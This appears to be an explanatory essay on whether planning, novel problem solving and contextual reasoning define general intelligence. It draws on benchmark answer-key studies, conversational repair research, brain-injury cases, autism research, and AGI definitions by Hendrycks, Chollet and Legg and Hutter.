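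Psychologists also disagree about what the task measures. When one team replaced the director with a camera, people's performance didn't change, so the difficulty may have less to do with other minds than with ignoring an object in front of you. But *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* reports that adults made more errors when following a speaker's point of view than when following an arbitrary rule. The difficulty also depends on the set-up. In a pilot study by Hawkins and colleagues with a smaller grid of simple shapes, listeners almost never chose the hidden object, even when the director's words were ambiguous.

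### When the answer key is wrong

In all of these experiments, someone knew the right answer. The liar knew the statement was a lie, and the sender knew the email was sarcastic. Many written tests of social understanding have no such person, and their designers or a few paid readers wrote the answer key instead.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked nine such tests of social understanding and common sense, all used to evaluate AI systems. They gave 30 questions from each test to 117 online participants, who answered on sliders from 0 to 100 and stated their confidence. The table gives the share of answers that matched the official ones.

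| What the test asks about | Answer options | Answers matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| What characters believe and will do | 2 | 82% |
| Irony | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73% |
| Fantasy worlds | 2 | 73% |
| Whether an action is permissible | 2 | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Whether a remark is supportive | 3 | 45% |

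The average is 69.7 per cent. On the last test, which asks whether remarks are supportive, neutral or unsupportive, people did somewhat better than chance, though still badly if the answer key is right. With three possible answers, the chance level is 33 per cent by Ying and colleagues' own rule. They give it as 50 per cent, which would put people below chance.

The answer key often doesn't seem to be right. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is keyed as unsupportive, but participants rated it 69 out of 100 on average, where 100 means definitely supportive, and their reading is understandable. In another question, a woman searches her house because she fears there may be a robber, and participants rate possible reasons for the search. The official answer is that she was afraid of criminals, but "be safe" was also an option, and most participants rated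 all three options as highly likely. Anyone who rated "be safe" even a point or two higher than the official answer was marked wrong.

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish between a bad answer key, an ambiguous question and people who can't do the task. Suppose 90 out of 100 people call a remark supportive and the answer key marks it unsupportive. They score 10 per cent, but because they agree with one another, the key is most likely wrong. If 50 confidently give one answer and 50 confidently give the other, the question is probably ambiguous. Participants split this way over "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one", which is labelled ironic. People seem unable to do the task only when their answers are scattered and they are unsure, and even then the question may just be badly worded.

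A majority can also be wrong, as most people are about Wason's cards, but anyone can prove the right answer to that problem by turning the cards over. No such proof exists for whether a remark is supportive, which depends largely on how people normally take it. The writer may still have meant something that most readers missed, and an answer key based on other readers' judgments can't show that.

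Bad keys explain only part of the mismatch. In the stories about what characters believe, the answer generally follows from the plot, so at least some of the 18 per cent of answers that differed from the key were probably real mistakes. Other mismatches may have come from the sliders, since ratings of 49 and 51 on a yes-or-no question count as opposite answers even though both suggest uncertainty. Ying and colleagues don't estimate how much each cause contributed, so their 69.7 per cent can't be used to measure how well people read social situations. It is still a good reason to distrust any test that treats the key as infallible.

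### How much common sense is shared

Colin understood Marta because both took it for granted that people meet their visiting relatives. If people share few such assumptions, they should misunderstand each other often. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured how much common sense people share. They collected 4,407 claims that someone might call common sense, from proverbs to statements about the physical world, and had 2,046 people rate samples of them. Each person stated whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most other people would. By this measure, a claim is common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree.

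Whiting and Watts found that plainly worded factual claims about everyday physical things came closest to being common sense. People who were better at reading emotions gave answers that more closely matched other people's, while age and gender made little difference. They also found very few claims that a large group of people all shared. Only a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims.

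Universal agreement is a very demanding standard. If 95 per cent of people accept a claim, two people chosen at random will usually both accept it, but the chance that twenty such people all do is only about 36 per cent (0.95^20). Two people in conversation need to share only the few beliefs that matter at that moment. Many of these are facts about trains, stations and the time, which is where Whiting and Watts found the most agreement. Their result is more useful for explaining why strangers misjudge each other on moral and political subjects, or why a few designers can write an answer key that seems obvious to them and odd to everybody else.

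### Asking "Huh?"

People talking face to face can ask when they don't understand, which most of these experiments don't allow. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues filmed families and friends chatting in twelve languages on five continents, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes, and rarely went five minutes without doing so.

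In all twelve languages, listeners use the same three kinds of question. They can say "Huh?", which signals a problem without saying where it is. They can ask about one part, as in "Who?", which shows that they understood the rest. Or they can offer a guess, such as "She had a boy?", and ask the speaker to confirm it. Listeners tend to use the most specific question they can, although "Huh?" would be less work. They use "Huh?" mainly when there is noise, two people talk at once or they are busy with something else. If the first question doesn't solve the problem, the next is usually more specific.

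Repair is also quick. The question and answer together take about as long as the original remark. When someone asks "Who?", the speaker gives a name and the conversation continues.

Conversational turns last about two seconds on average, so one repair every 1.4 minutes is roughly one every forty turns. This suggests that people follow most of what their friends and families say. However, the true rate of misunderstanding could be lower or higher, because Dingemanse and colleagues counted problems of hearing as well as of understanding and couldn't count misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

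A speaker can sometimes notice a misunderstanding that the listener has missed. Suppose that Colin has forgotten where the pub is and replies, "Shame, see you on Monday." His reply shows Marta that he has misunderstood, though he has no doubts about his interpretation, and she can tell him, "No, I can stay until eight." The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff described this kind of correction in 1992 as the last defence of mutual understanding that conversation provides. It works only if the listener replies and the reply reveals the mistake.

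*Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that repairs were "widely initiated but often uncompleted". People point out that they don't understand or have been misunderstood, but the problem often goes unresolved. On a forum, the other person may have left hours ago and have little reason to come back. Repair therefore depends on the medium and on whether people want to understand each other, as well as on their ability.

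### Are the experiments unfair?

The laboratory results are worth taking seriously even though the experimenters designed the tasks to produce errors. Keysar and colleagues chose objects that the same word could describe equally well, and the director never spoke carefully. Kruger and colleagues removed the rest of the correspondence. Bond and DePaulo left out every study in which the judge and the speaker knew each other. In most of these tasks people couldn't ask what the other person meant, although at home they ask every minute or two.

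The objection holds against anyone who quotes the error rates as if they applied to daily life. A 30 per cent error rate on instructions chosen for their ambiguity doesn't mean that people misunderstand 30 per cent of instructions. But experimenters have a good reason to use hard cases, because if everyone gets everything right, the results can't show how people work out what is meant or what makes them fail.

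In many situations outside the laboratory, people also can't ask what someone meant. The reader of a will can't consult its writer. Bond and DePaulo point out that American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour when deciding whom to believe, but 54 per cent accuracy is poor support for that practice. The email readers could have asked the sender in real life, but most felt sure they had understood.

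### Guessing first and correcting later

Most people correctly understand a friend's ordinary remarks the first time, but they are bad at reading strangers' hidden thoughts, written sarcasm and lies. If contextual reasoning means reading people correctly the first time, a definition of general intelligence that required people to do this reliably in all these cases would exclude nearly everyone, so it would fail by the shortfall argument. Requiring people to detect a stranger's lies would be even worse, because the evidence that anyone can do so from behaviour alone is so weak.

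Noticing and repairing mistakes better describes what makes people dependable in conversation. It also fits relevance theory, which holds that listeners stop at the first satisfactory interpretation. They can do this because a wrong interpretation usually takes only a "Who?" and two seconds to correct. Checking every remark against all the facts that might be relevant would take far longer than correcting the occasional mistake, just as searching further ahead wasted effort in the planning games.

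But repair can't replace reading other people. To ask "Who?" at the right moment, Colin must have understood the rest of the sentence and seen that Marta knows something he doesn't. Dingemanse and colleagues take this as evidence of a fully developed theory of mind, because a person has to track differences between what she understands and what others understand. Repair also takes little effort overall because people rarely need it. If their first guesses about ordinary remarks were as poor as their guesses about lies, they would have to stop after nearly every sentence.

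A definition could therefore reasonably require someone to reach an understanding good enough for the purpose when talking with a cooperative person who will answer questions. The recordings are good evidence that ordinary speakers do this in every language Dingemanse and colleagues studied. The threshold would have to be much lower for a will or a one-line email, where the reader can't ask or doesn't think to.

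## People who lack one of the three capacities

Nearly every adult can plan a little, solve some unfamiliar problems and follow a friend's conversation, so a critic has to look beyond typical adults to find a generally intelligent person who completely lacks one of these capacities. Neurologists have described people who come close to fitting that description after a tumour, an illness or an accident. Autistic people also come up in this debate, often because of a mistaken belief that they can't tell what others think. A person's worth doesn't depend on whether they are a counterexample to a definition.

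### A high IQ and a disorganised life

The neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985. Their patient E.V.R. was an accountant, happily married with two children and a leader in his community. When he was 35, an operation to remove a brain tumour left him with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes, behind the forehead. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then became too unreliable and disorganised to stay in work, and that he started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he had to move in with his parents.

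His IQ was still over 130, higher than that of about 98 per cent of people, according to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, but even fairly simple tasks took him hours. To choose a restaurant, he would compare the menus and seating plans and drive to each place to see how busy it was, and he still couldn't decide.

E.V.R. kept some of his ability to plan. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him hypothetical social problems in 1991, he suggested solutions and foresaw their consequences at least as well as healthy people do. But he couldn't settle on a course of action and carry it out. His difficulties were far worse than finishing a thesis late or not using a gym membership, and they began with an injury. He had still managed to start a business, though unwisely, so he is an example of very poor planning rather than a complete lack of it.

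Ordinary tests miss such problems partly because the examiner tells the patient what to do, when to start and when to stop. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) gave three patients with head injuries two tests in which they had to organise the work themselves. In the first, the patients ran errands in a street of shops. They had to buy a few small things, such as a brown loaf, and be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting. They also had to find out four facts, such as the coldest place in Britain the day before, and post them on a card. They were supposed to spend as little as possible and not to enter a shop without buying something. In the second test, they had 15 minutes to divide between six simple desk jobs.

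All three patients scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests for frontal damage. But all three had severe difficulty with both new tests. They typically spent too long on one job, and on the errands they were inefficient and broke the rules. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed the right intentions but failed to return to them later unless something in front of them reminded them. For example, a half-finished pile of sums reminds you to do more sums but not to move on to the next job.

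These tests last half an hour at most, so they don't directly measure planning over months. But someone who can't return to an intention after ten minutes will probably struggle with a year-long course unless somebody else keeps track of it. Later experiments with longer horizons suggest the same. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients with similar injuries who had trouble making a workable plan for saving money, and others who found fewer suitable flats than healthy people, despite searching for longer.

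### What the IQ tests missed

The case for E.V.R. and the errand patients as counterexamples relies on their high IQs. But standard IQ tests give a lot of weight to vocabulary and general knowledge, which people can retain after an injury. Psychologists distinguish such knowledge from *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out which shape comes next in a series. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) tested the fluid intelligence of patients with frontal lobe damage who had superior scores on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most popular IQ test, and found impairments of 20 to 60 points. Fluid intelligence is the ability most closely related to *g*, the general factor that Spearman found.

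The patients may therefore have lost much more than the ability to organise a day. But they can still be counterexamples if they are generally intelligent, even if they are less intelligent than before. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) reports an average fluid score of 91 in a larger group of frontal patients, compared with 104 for healthy people of similar age and background. About a quarter of the general population scores below 91, and hardly anyone would say that a quarter of the population lacks general intelligence.

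Researchers also disagree about how much frontal injuries affect fluid intelligence. In *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008) found that 80 people with frontal damage did as well on a puzzle test from a newer Wechsler scale as 80 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. They acknowledge that the puzzles may be a poor measure of fluid intelligence. Both groups could also have declined, since everyone tested had a brain injury. A later large study by Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, linked losses of fluid intelligence mainly to the right frontal lobe, as Neuroscience News reports in *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*.

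Roca and colleagues asked whether a loss of fluid intelligence could explain the patients' other difficulties. If it could, patients should do as well on other tests as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence score. They gave 44 patients two traditional tests, sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing and listing words that begin with a given letter. They then gave 21 of the patients a wider set of tests, including the hotel task, in which people have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills and proofreading, and should spend about three minutes on each. In another test, people read short stories and said whether a character had unintentionally said something hurtful, a *faux pas*.

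| Test | Patients' average | Healthy people's average | Clear difference at the same fluid score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Listing words (number of words) | 34 | 42 | No |
| Hotel task (minutes away from the ideal division of time) | 9.7 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Spotting a faux pas (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

Fluid intelligence seems to account for the card-sorting errors but not for all of the difficulty with organising time or judging social situations. The result for listing words was borderline, but *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that patients with frontal lobe damage listed fewer words even after adjusting for fluid intelligence. If organising time and judging social situations are partly separate from fluid intelligence, a person can lose some of either skill without becoming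 equally worse at solving new problems.

But none of these patients had lost a capacity altogether. On average they judged 17.5 out of 20 stories correctly. On the hotel task, someone who spent all 15 minutes on one job would be 24 minutes off the ideal, with 12 minutes too many on that job and 3 too few on each of the other four. The average patient was less than ten minutes off, so most of them must have divided their time to some extent.

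Neurologists may never find someone who has lost planning and nothing else, because planning may not be a single component that an injury could remove. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, tested 32 people with injuries in many parts of the brain on a shorter hotel task, on decisions in everyday stories and on switching between tasks after a delay. Fluid intelligence again did not explain the patients' difficulties. People who did badly on one test didn't generally do badly on the others, and the worst-affected patients had damage in quite different places. Smith and colleagues suspect that lifelike tasks combine so many mental processes that an injury almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them.

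A person's ability to invent can also decline while their test scores stay high. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect who scored average or above on a wide range of tests after damage to the front of his brain, but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. He is a good counterexample to a definition of general intelligence that requires original professional work, but his scores suggest that he could probably still solve some kinds of new problems.

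### Living without a personal future

Planning usually involves imagining what a future day will be like. A Canadian known as K.C. lost this ability in 1981, at age 30, when a motorcycle accident caused widespread brain damage. He also couldn't remember any event from his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would do the next day, K.C. said his mind was blank, and compared the question to being told to find a chair in an empty room. He could still hold a conversation, play chess and cards, and recall many facts he had learned before the accident.

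Other people with severe amnesia have had similar difficulty. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that when a researcher asked the patient H.M. in 1992 what he would do tomorrow, he replied "whatever is beneficial". In 2007 Hassabis and his colleagues asked five people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach. Four of them gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people did. The scenes came in fragments that didn't fit together in space, and *From memory to prospection* mentions people who could imagine only the sky.

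We might expect someone who can't picture next week not to care about it either. Psychologists measure how much people care about the future by offering them choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A common formula for the results is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the later reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the person today. The number k measures impatience. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in a hundred days is worth $50 now, so the person would take $60 today instead but turn down $40. Someone who didn't care about the future at all would take any sum today over the later reward.

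In 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues reported that K.C.'s choices were within the normal range for patience and consistency. He chose to wait for larger rewards even though he couldn't imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he was waiting. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes similar results in other people with amnesia. It also describes an experiment in which healthy people became more patient when researchers prompted them to imagine spending the reward, but people with amnesia did not. Imagining the future can evidently increase patience, but ordinary patience doesn't depend on it.

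Memory loss does impair some choices about the future. In one card game, players have to discover that two of the four decks lose money in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, people with hippocampal damage never learned to prefer the better decks, even without a pause between cards. People with frontal damage like E.V.R.'s tended to prefer the losing decks, but people with hippocampal damage had no preference, so they probably had trouble learning which decks were better.

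Choosing $100 later over $40 now is also much simpler than planning, because the person has no steps to put in order and nothing to remember. K.C. would soon have forgotten any plan he made, so he probably couldn't have kept to one for a month by himself. That makes him a better counterexample than E.V.R. to the claim that general intelligence requires unaided long-term planning. Most people who watched him talk and play chess would have considered him generally intelligent. Someone who agrees with Chollet that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills could reasonably disagree, because K.C. learned new facts very slowly.

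### Autism and misunderstanding in both directions

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used two dolls to act out a story for children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The researchers asked the children where Sally would look for it. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box, while more than four-fifths of the other children, including those with Down's syndrome, chose the basket. Many psychologists came to believe that autistic people lack a theory of mind. If so, autistic people with high general ability would be clear counterexamples to the claim that general intelligence requires contextual reasoning.

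But four of the autistic children got the answer right, and autistic adults come much closer to other people on such tests. In *Reading the mind in the eyes and cognitive ability*, 159 autistic people and 505 others looked at photographs of people's eyes and judged what each person was thinking or feeling. The autistic group's average was 0.37 standard deviations lower, or 0.44 after adjusting for IQ. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen autistic person would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were equal.

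Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, reject the idea altogether. They point to well-known findings that other researchers failed to reproduce, and to tests of theory of mind that don't correlate with one another or predict how people get on socially. Weak correlations between the tests make it hard to say which ability a low score reflects, though autistic people may still find some of the tests difficult. Livingston, Carr and Shah (2018), in *Recent Advances and New Directions in Measuring Theory of Mind in Autistic Adults*, also think flaws in the adult tests limit what those tests can explain about autism.

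In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand someone who experiences the world differently. He called this the *double empathy problem*. *The social self* quotes his definition, a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". If a non-autistic man takes an autistic colleague's flat tone for boredom, and she misses his hint that he wants to leave, he has misread her as much as she has misread him, but psychologists have usually counted only her mistake.

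*Do you feel me?* notes that Milton based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a small amount of interview research, but researchers have since tested it. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, each telling it to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. Rapport was also lower in the mixed chains. But in a larger study of 311 people that Crompton and colleagues published in 2025, all three kinds of chain passed on information about equally well.

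Other evidence is also mixed. Non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, which fits Milton's argument. But according to *Do you feel me?*, autistic people were equally bad at recognising emotions in autistic faces, so being similar to someone doesn't always help. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that eye contact and small responses such as "mm-hm" go with better rapport between non-autistic people, while autistic pairs get on better with fewer of them. An observer who judged conversations by these signs would therefore underrate some good ones between autistic people.

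If Milton is even partly right, a person's score for contextual reasoning depends on both their ability and whom they are trying to understand. Two people can each be good at reading their own friends and bad at reading each other. Autistic people as a group therefore don't lack contextual reasoning and can't serve as examples of people without it. But many autistic people who are obviously generally intelligent find it hard to follow what non-autistic people mean. They are counterexamples to a definition of general intelligence that requires someone to read non-autistic people as easily as non-autistic people read one another.

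### How much a few patients can show

One genuine exception refutes a strict requirement, so E.V.R.'s case is enough if the description of him is accurate. It is weaker evidence of what such injuries *usually* do, because neurologists are more likely to write about striking cases. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man whose intellect and social behaviour were largely intact over eight years of testing, despite a severe frontal injury much like that of Gage, the railway foreman whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848.

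A more serious objection is that E.V.R. and K.C. were both injured as adults. They had already spent decades planning, learning and remembering, and may have been relying on abilities they could not have acquired without those capacities. People might then need long-term planning to become generally intelligent but not to remain so.

Childhood brain injuries provide some evidence. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but took little account of the consequences of their decisions. They also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, unlike people injured as adults, who usually still know how they ought to behave. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose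 hippocampal damage dated from birth or childhood. They couldn't reliably remember the day's events, but they had attended mainstream schools and learned to speak, read and write about as well as many of their classmates. Five people are too few to settle the question, and all of them had parents and teachers to organise their lives, but a mind can evidently develop a wide range of abilities despite severe problems with memory or judgement from an early age.

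Losing several capacities at once might matter much more than losing one. A person known as R. comes closest to a test of this. According to *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, an infection in 1980 destroyed his hippocampus on both sides and damaged much of his frontal lobes. He has profound amnesia, but his intelligence is within the normal range. His scans aren't enough to conclude that he can't plan or understand a social situation, since E.L.'s scans would have wrongly suggested the same about E.L. None of these patients clearly lacks more than one capacity, so someone who defines general intelligence as a cluster of capacities can accept all of these cases.

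The cases are weakest as evidence about novel problem solving. Duncan and colleagues' patients had lost some of this ability, and the architect had lost the part his profession depended on, but no one described here had lost all of it. A person with none of it would be helpless whenever a bus took a different route or a tap broke in an unfamiliar way, however much they had learned before, and we probably would not call them generally intelligent.

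## The case that the three capacities define general intelligence

If a person couldn't solve any unfamiliar problems, hardly anyone would call them generally intelligent. That reaction to an imagined person favours the definitional view, but it doesn't explain why novel problem solving matters. Reactions to K.C., who could play chess but probably couldn't have kept to a plan for a month, are also less clear. Defenders of the view need to argue from what general intelligence is to show that it requires these capacities.

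### What psychologists mean by "intelligence"

The simplest argument is that intelligence researchers use the word this way. *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society, started a bitter public dispute in the autumn of 1994. Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware thought many of the book's critics were misinforming the public, so she drafted 25 conclusions that she considered mainstream. The Wall Street Journal printed them that December, signed by Gottfredson and 51 other academics.

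The first conclusion in Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994) describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. The list omits contextual reasoning, unless that is part of making sense of one's surroundings, which the statement also mentions. Another conclusion is that IQ has a "moderate but robust" relation to social competence, which suggests that the signatories considered the two distinct.

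The signatures are weaker evidence for this definition than they seem. Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign, and 48 of the 100 who replied in time declined. Only seven of them did so because they thought the statement didn't represent the mainstream. Others disliked its presentation, feared for their funding or gave no reason. But those invited had only a few days to accept or refuse all 25 conclusions as they stood, including several about IQ differences between racial groups, and weren't asked separately whether planning belonged in the definition.

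Other psychologists define intelligence differently. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, in *Intelligence* (1996), a report for the American Psychological Association, note that two dozen prominent theorists had recently given two dozen somewhat different definitions. Legg and Hutter quote 18 definitions by psychologists in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Three mention new problems or situations, but only Gottfredson's mentions planning.

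Social understanding may matter more to the public than to psychologists. Neisser and colleagues describe a study in which parents in San Jose, California, described what makes a six- or seven-year-old intelligent. Parents in every group except Anglo-Americans considered motivation, social skills and practical school skills at least as important as cognitive ability.

Anyone who defines intelligence by a list of capacities has to explain why the list includes planning but not, say, a good memory. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter suggest that someone without one of Gottfredson's capacities would be less able to achieve goals in a wide range of situations. That is a good reason to include planning, but it is no longer an argument from how psychologists use the word "intelligence". Planning now belongs on the list only if it helps people achieve their goals.

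### Letting test scores decide

A list of capacities would also be less arbitrary if it were based on test results. If people who plan well also tend to do well on vocabulary tests and number series, that is some reason to group planning with those abilities. An ability unrelated to the others would look more like a separate talent.

Emotional ability does well by this standard. In a 2014 study by Carolyn MacCann and colleagues, 688 college students took tests of recognising, understanding and managing emotions, along with standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. In one model that fitted the scores well, emotional ability correlated 0.80 with the general factor, *g*, which means *g* accounted for about 64 per cent (0.8²) of the differences between students in emotional ability. But the emotion tests take their answer keys from experts or majority opinion, so a high score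 may partly reflect knowing the conventional answer.

The evidence about planning comes mostly from short puzzles. In the Tower of London, a person moves coloured balls between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. Josef Unterrainer and colleagues reported in 2004 that healthy adults with higher fluid intelligence tended to do better. But solving a puzzle in a minute or two is a poor guide to planning a year-long course. In the hotel task, fluid intelligence didn't fully explain the difficulty frontal lobe patients had in dividing their time between jobs, so less structured planning may depend partly on something else.

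Practical knowledge seems even more separate from what intelligence tests measure. Neisser and colleagues report that managers' unspoken knowledge of how to handle situations at work was relatively independent of their intelligence test scores, though it was related to their job performance. They also describe expert gamblers on harness races who weighed as many as seven factors at once, and whose skill was unrelated to their IQ. Other psychologists have criticised the research on managers.

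Even a very high correlation wouldn't show that general intelligence requires a capacity. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but a person can walk without arms. Correlations show which abilities tend to vary together among people who mostly have all of them, so they don't show what a mind would be like without one of those abilities.

### Two published lists

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of correlations between test scores. They divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of a total score, and define AGI as a score of 100 per cent. All three capacities come under "on-the-spot reasoning", which is divided into induction (4 per cent), deduction (2 per cent), theory of mind (2 per cent), planning (1 per cent) and adaptation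 to unstated rules (1 per cent).

Planning therefore has the same weight as judging simple musical patterns, and a tenth of the weight of mental speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer. In the example question on planning, someone has a 14-day trip and wants to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, with each travel day counting for both cities. A friend will be in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and the other two cities. The answer, which a person could work out in a few minutes, is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

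Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties but give them no weights. Planning is one of six "executive functions", along with setting goals, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks. Remembering to carry out a planned action at the right moment, which the errand patients found so hard, comes under memory. They treat problem solving and social cognition as faculties in their own right, and call them "composite" because they combine several others.

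| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1% of the total, within on-the-spot reasoning | One of six executive functions |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | The purpose of on-the-spot reasoning (10% in all) | Part of problem solving, a faculty of its own |
| Social understanding | Theory of mind, 2% of the total | Social cognition, a faculty of its own |
| Result of a serious weakness | A lower score | The system doesn't match human generality |

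The two teams agree that all three capacities belong to general intelligence, which gives some support to the definitional view. But they give the same standing to hearing, memory and many other abilities, so neither list singles out these three. The difference in the last row means that a system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, while a serious weakness in executive functions would disqualify a system on Burnell and colleagues' list. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links between the faculties and real-world performance.

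### Why stored skill isn't enough

The case for novel problem solving rests on more than its inclusion in a list. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that built-in knowledge can produce skill without intelligence, just as practice can. For example, a program that works through every possible game of noughts and crosses can play perfectly without ever facing a position that is new to it.

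We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in a person. Chollet thinks this is reasonable because nobody is born knowing chess. A good player must have learned it, using abilities that could also be used to learn many other things. The skill is evidence of those abilities only because of how people acquire it, so the same skill acquired another way might not be evidence of them.

Chollet ranks minds and machines by how much novelty they can handle. Some can handle new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs they haven't seen. Others can handle a broad family of tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The highest level can handle entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to anything met before. He calls this level "general intelligence", within the range of tasks that fit human experience. He notes that people today cope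 with situations that no earlier human faced, so evolution can't have prepared them for each one.

The time taken to solve a problem also matters. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* that solving a hard problem immediately may only show experience, and that solving it eventually may only take the patience to try a vast number of possible solutions. They conclude that intelligence is more like adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

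The requirement for novel problem solving follows almost directly from the meaning of "general". A generally intelligent mind does well in a wide range of situations, and nobody can prepare for all of them. It will therefore meet some for which it has no learned procedure, and if it always fails in those, its range is limited to what it has prepared for.

The argument also covers much of contextual reasoning, because conversations are full of remarks that nobody has heard before. Colin had no learned procedure for "My sister's train gets in at eight." But the argument doesn't cover long-term planning, because somebody could solve unfamiliar problems quickly and never work on one for longer than an afternoon.

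Intelligence may involve more than handling novelty. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, one speaker doubts that learning new skills efficiently is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of it. A retired judge who now learns slowly may still give excellent advice on a new dispute, and most people would call that intelligent.

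LeCun and his co-authors object to the word "general". Chollet admits that human-level generality is "only 'general' in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms and argue that definitions based on human abilities are circular.

But the argument for novel problem solving requires only that the range of tasks be too wide to prepare for, whether or not human abilities set that range. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the term "general intelligence" but keep this capacity. They propose an ideal of adaptability instead, which includes how quickly a mind learns new tasks and how many it can learn.

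Their objection is stronger against contextual reasoning. Understanding other people is important in nearly every human activity, so any range of tasks drawn from human life will include it. A mind that had never met another mind might do well at a very wide range of other tasks, and calling it less general would partly reflect our choice of tasks.

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid choosing tasks in this way. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper than *Universal Intelligence*, say that a definition has to cover the essence of human intelligence and other possibilities as well. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

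Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
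- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle as a basis for measuring intelligence.

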